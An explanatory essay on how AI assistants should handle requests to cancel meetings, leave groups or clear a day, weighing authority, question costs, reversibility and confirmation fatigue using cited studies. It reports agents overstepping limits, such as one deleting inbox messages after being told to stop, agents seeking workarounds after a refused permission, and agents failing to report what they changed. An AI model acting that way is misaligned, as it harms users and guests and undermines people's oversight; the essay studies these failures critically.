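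Shi and DiFranzo deny only that access proves authority. One could object that canceling meetings is part of an assistant's job, and that an agent that doubted Lena every time would be useless to her. Omar can prevent this by giving her the authority to cancel his meetings, either directly or in her agent's instructions. If he hasn't, the agent needs to ask him, since Lena's "yes" only confirms what she wants.

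By default, some capable models usually drop a promise to one person when someone else calls it off. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*. An assistant in a team chat promised one person something, such as booking a room, and then somebody else cancelled it. Without instructions on who may do that, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise on a colleague's direct word in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. The researchers then added a paragraph stating that only the requester, or someone the requester names, may cancel. With this rule, when somebody without that right tried to cancel, Qwen3.8-27B checked with the requester in 46% of runs, up from 20%, and gpt-6.1-sol in 98%, up from 71%. Overall accuracy rose from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50% to 81% for gpt-6.1-sol.

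The paragraph didn't fix the opposite mistake in two smaller models, which often carried out promises that the requester had withdrawn. Promises also differ from meetings, so the results may not carry over. Still, adding a similar paragraph about whose meetings an agent may cancel would take little effort.

### The owner who wants out of the group

Dana owns the hiking group and says "get rid of the hiking group". She may want to stop hearing from the group, in which case muting or archiving the chat is enough. If she wants to stop running it, she can leave and the others can carry on. Deleting the group is necessary only if she wants to end it for everyone.

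If the group's owner says "get me out of it", the agent can rule out deleting the group and only needs to settle who takes over. Some apps automatically assign a new admin, so an agent that leaves without asking may leave eleven people with an admin nobody chose. The agent could ask, "Should Omar run the group after you leave?", and write to Omar before making him owner.

If Dana doesn't answer, muting the chat is a reasonable stopgap. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. It describes LookOut, an early scheduling assistant for Outlook that read emails for proposed meeting times. If LookOut couldn't identify a day, it opened the right week and left the rest to the user. Muting follows the same idea because it changes nothing for the other hikers and Dana can still choose any of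 the larger steps.

### "Clear my Friday"

A request about a whole day can cover several roles at once. Suppose Dana's Friday looks like this:

| Entry | Dana's role | What deleting it does | What would free her time with less effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning session, six guests | Organizer | Cancels it for six other people | Declining for herself, or moving it |
| Job interview, one candidate | Organizer | Cancels it for the candidate | Asking a colleague to hold it |
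| Team meeting | Attendee | Declines | Declining |
| Supplier call | Attendee | Declines | Declining |
| "Buy train tickets" | No guests | Removes her reminder | Leaving it alone |

An agent that deleted everything on the day's calendar would cancel meetings for seven people and lose a reminder that Dana probably still needs. One that asked about each entry would ask her five questions. A better agent would first sort the entries by role, then decline the two meetings she attends, leave the reminder, and ask one question about both the planning session and the interview.

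Microsoft's *Send automatic replies (out of office) from Outlook* describes an option for this kind of request, "Decline and cancel my meetings during this period", which covers both roles. When Microsoft introduced the feature on the web, Outlook listed the events during the absence and let the user untick any she wanted to keep. It ticked all meetings with attendees by default, but not entries without attendees, since those are usually reminders.

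The treatment of reminders is sensible. But the ticks also cover meetings the user organizes, so a user who approves the list without reading it cancels those meetings. An agent could tick the invitations to decline and leave each meeting Dana organizes unticked until Dana chooses what should happen to it.

### What a question costs

A person needs time to read and answer a question, so the agent should ask only when it expects the answer to save more time than that. LookOut already did this by estimating the probability that the user wanted help, then choosing whichever of doing nothing, asking or acting had the highest expected value. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to language models. Its agent estimates how much better it could act, on average, after getting an answer, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of the question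 on the user.

If one question is sure to settle the matter, the rule becomes short:

```
ask when   p × L > c

p = the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong
L = the cost of acting on a wrong guess
c = the cost of the question
```

The figures below are illustrative, with all costs in minutes:

| | Canceling, with Dana as organizer | Declining, with Dana as attendee |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's confidence in its guess | 90% | 90% |
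| Chance of error (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of an error (L) | 30 | 2 |
| Expected cost of acting (p × L) | 3 | 0.2 |
| Cost of a question (c) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Better choice | Ask | Act, and tell her |
| Confidence needed to act without asking | Over 98.3% | Over 75% |

The last row is the time a question takes divided by the time an error wastes. For an organizer's agent, that is half a minute divided by 30 minutes, or 1/60, so it should cancel without asking only if it expects to be wrong less than once in 60 times. Dana could make it that certain by saying something like "call it off for everyone".

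The result depends on whose time the agent counts. Of the 30 minutes, the six guests might lose 27 rearranging their day, and Dana might lose three. An agent that counted only Dana's time would get an expected loss of 0.3 minutes and cancel without asking. The agent has to count the guests' time too, because they never agreed to that risk.

The agent can also take a smaller action instead of asking. If it is 90% sure that Dana wants the meeting canceled, it could decline for her and tell her that the others still plan to meet. Suppose that, if she did want a cancellation, reading this and having the meeting canceled would take her two minutes. Declining would then take an expected 1.8 minutes of her time, which is worse than asking but better than canceling on a guess. If Dana is on a plane and can't answer, the agent should decline for her.

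Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, none of which involved a calendar. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are both now well behind the leading models.

Another approach limits the agent to a fixed number of interruptions per session. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) reports that, in tests, agents with such a limit scored 3.0 to 4.2 more reward points than agents that asked whenever a question should raise their confidence by a set amount, with the same expected burden on the user. Unlike the rule above, the confidence rule ignored how much harm an error would do. A strict limit would also serve Dana poorly if her agent used up its questions on declines before it reached the planning session.

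### What can Dana take back?

A wrong guess costs less if she can reverse it, but restoring an entry isn't the same as restoring the meeting:

| Action | What comes back | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The organizer deletes one event in Google Calendar | The event, from the trash, for 30 days | The guests' answers, any notices already sent, and perhaps the room |
| The organizer deletes "this and following events" in a series | Nothing | Every date from that one on |
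| An attendee removes an event from Google Calendar | Usually nothing from the trash | The notice to the organizer |
| An attendee declines and keeps the entry | Her acceptance, if she changes her answer | The notice to the organizer |
| The organizer hands a meeting over in Outlook | The meeting, if the new organizer returns it | Cancellations sent to outside guests |

Dana could restore her own meeting from the trash, but six people would have to answer again. She probably couldn't restore Omar's meeting herself, because Google says that a deleted event doesn't appear in the trash of someone who couldn't edit the calendar it was created on. The consequences of that deletion are still easier to repair, because she only has to send Omar one message asking him to invite her again. Shi and DiFranzo recommend judging undo by its consequences in this way, and checking more carefully before actions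 that are harder to repair.

Dana also has less than the full 30 days to restore the event in time for it to be useful. If the agent cancels Thursday's meeting on Monday and Dana finds out on Friday, the event is still in the trash, but the meeting time has passed. Colleagues may have filled that hour within minutes of the cancellation notice.

An undo function helps only if the agent promptly tells the user what it did. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a way to restore what they had changed, agents that had held back became more willing to act. Twelve of the 13 acted even though the search had counted a second matching record, and 11 of those 12 told the user about that record in at most half of the runs in which they acted. An agent that relies on undo should have to report what it changed and who has already received a notice.

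### Should an agent confirm every time?

A rule that the agent must always confirm is easy to state and enforce. It also doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, which could be misplaced in exactly the cases that matter.

There is some evidence for asking before every action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Participants blocked 53.9% when a model decided which actions to show them, and fewer still when they had written standing rules beforehand. Reviewing every action took only 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per prompt.

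If a question takes eight seconds, or 0.13 minutes, it is worth asking even for the attendee, because the expected time lost to a wrong decline was 0.2 minutes. But Yan's participants were already watching the assistant and only had to allow or deny. Dana would have to stop what she was doing, so a question might take more of her time.

The same participants approved 40% of the actions nobody had asked for. About a third let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

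People get worse at reviewing an agent's prompts over longer sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with its coding agent and met one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. They rejected it 13.6% of the time overall, and the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

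Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a shell command is harder to judge than a question about Omar and five other colleagues. But older research found the same habit elsewhere. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies from 2010 and 2012 in which people accepted consent dialogs because the dialogs looked familiar, and few paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation.

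The habit affects the calculation, which assumed that Dana would catch every mistake when asked. If she caught a mistaken cancellation only 13.6% of the time, asking would save 0.41 minutes of the expected three, less than the half minute it takes. A prompt she no longer reads isn't worth showing even for the most harmful deletion. Unnecessary questions about declines therefore do further harm, because they make her less likely to read the ones about cancellations.

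Fewer prompts aren't enough, though. In Yan's study, participants with standing rules saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were shown. Most had set their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. The kind of question may matter too. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that its coding agent presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan for clearing Dana's Friday may get more thought than five separate prompts.

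It is better for the agent to decide whether to ask based on an action's consequences. It should ask before any action that takes a meeting or group away from other people, unless the user has clearly requested that effect. If a request to decline an invitation is reasonably clear, the agent can decline without asking and then tell the user. Software should enforce the requirement to ask before removing something for other people, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop.

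### A bad question and a good one

Here is a bad confirmation question for the budget meeting when Dana organizes it:

> Allow delete_event for "Budget meeting"?

If an agent's question names the removal command but not its effect, a yes doesn't help the agent choose what to do. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states formally that a question has no information value if the answer doesn't change what the agent believes, what it may do, or which action is best.

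Agents often ask for approval without explaining what an action will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions and, by default, the agent Manus ask "Allow this action?" with no context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, users had let the agent proceed without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

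A better question would be:

> You organize Thursday's budget meeting. Should I mark you as absent so that Omar, Lena, Ines, Karl, Mei and Ravi can still meet, or cancel the meeting for everyone? If I cancel, all six will get a notification, and they'll have to respond to the invitation again if you restore the meeting.

Dana has to choose an outcome, so she can't answer this with a reflexive yes, and her choice tells the agent which operation to use. The question states her role, which the agent has already looked up, and names the people who would lose the meeting. The last sentence follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts should show whether the user can reverse an action.

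If she replies "neither" or doesn't reply, the agent should leave the meeting as it is. This needs an explicit rule because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, agents tend to look for a workaround when a user refuses permission. If she refused to cancel, for example, the agent could still empty the guest list with an update tool, which would have much the same effect on the other six.
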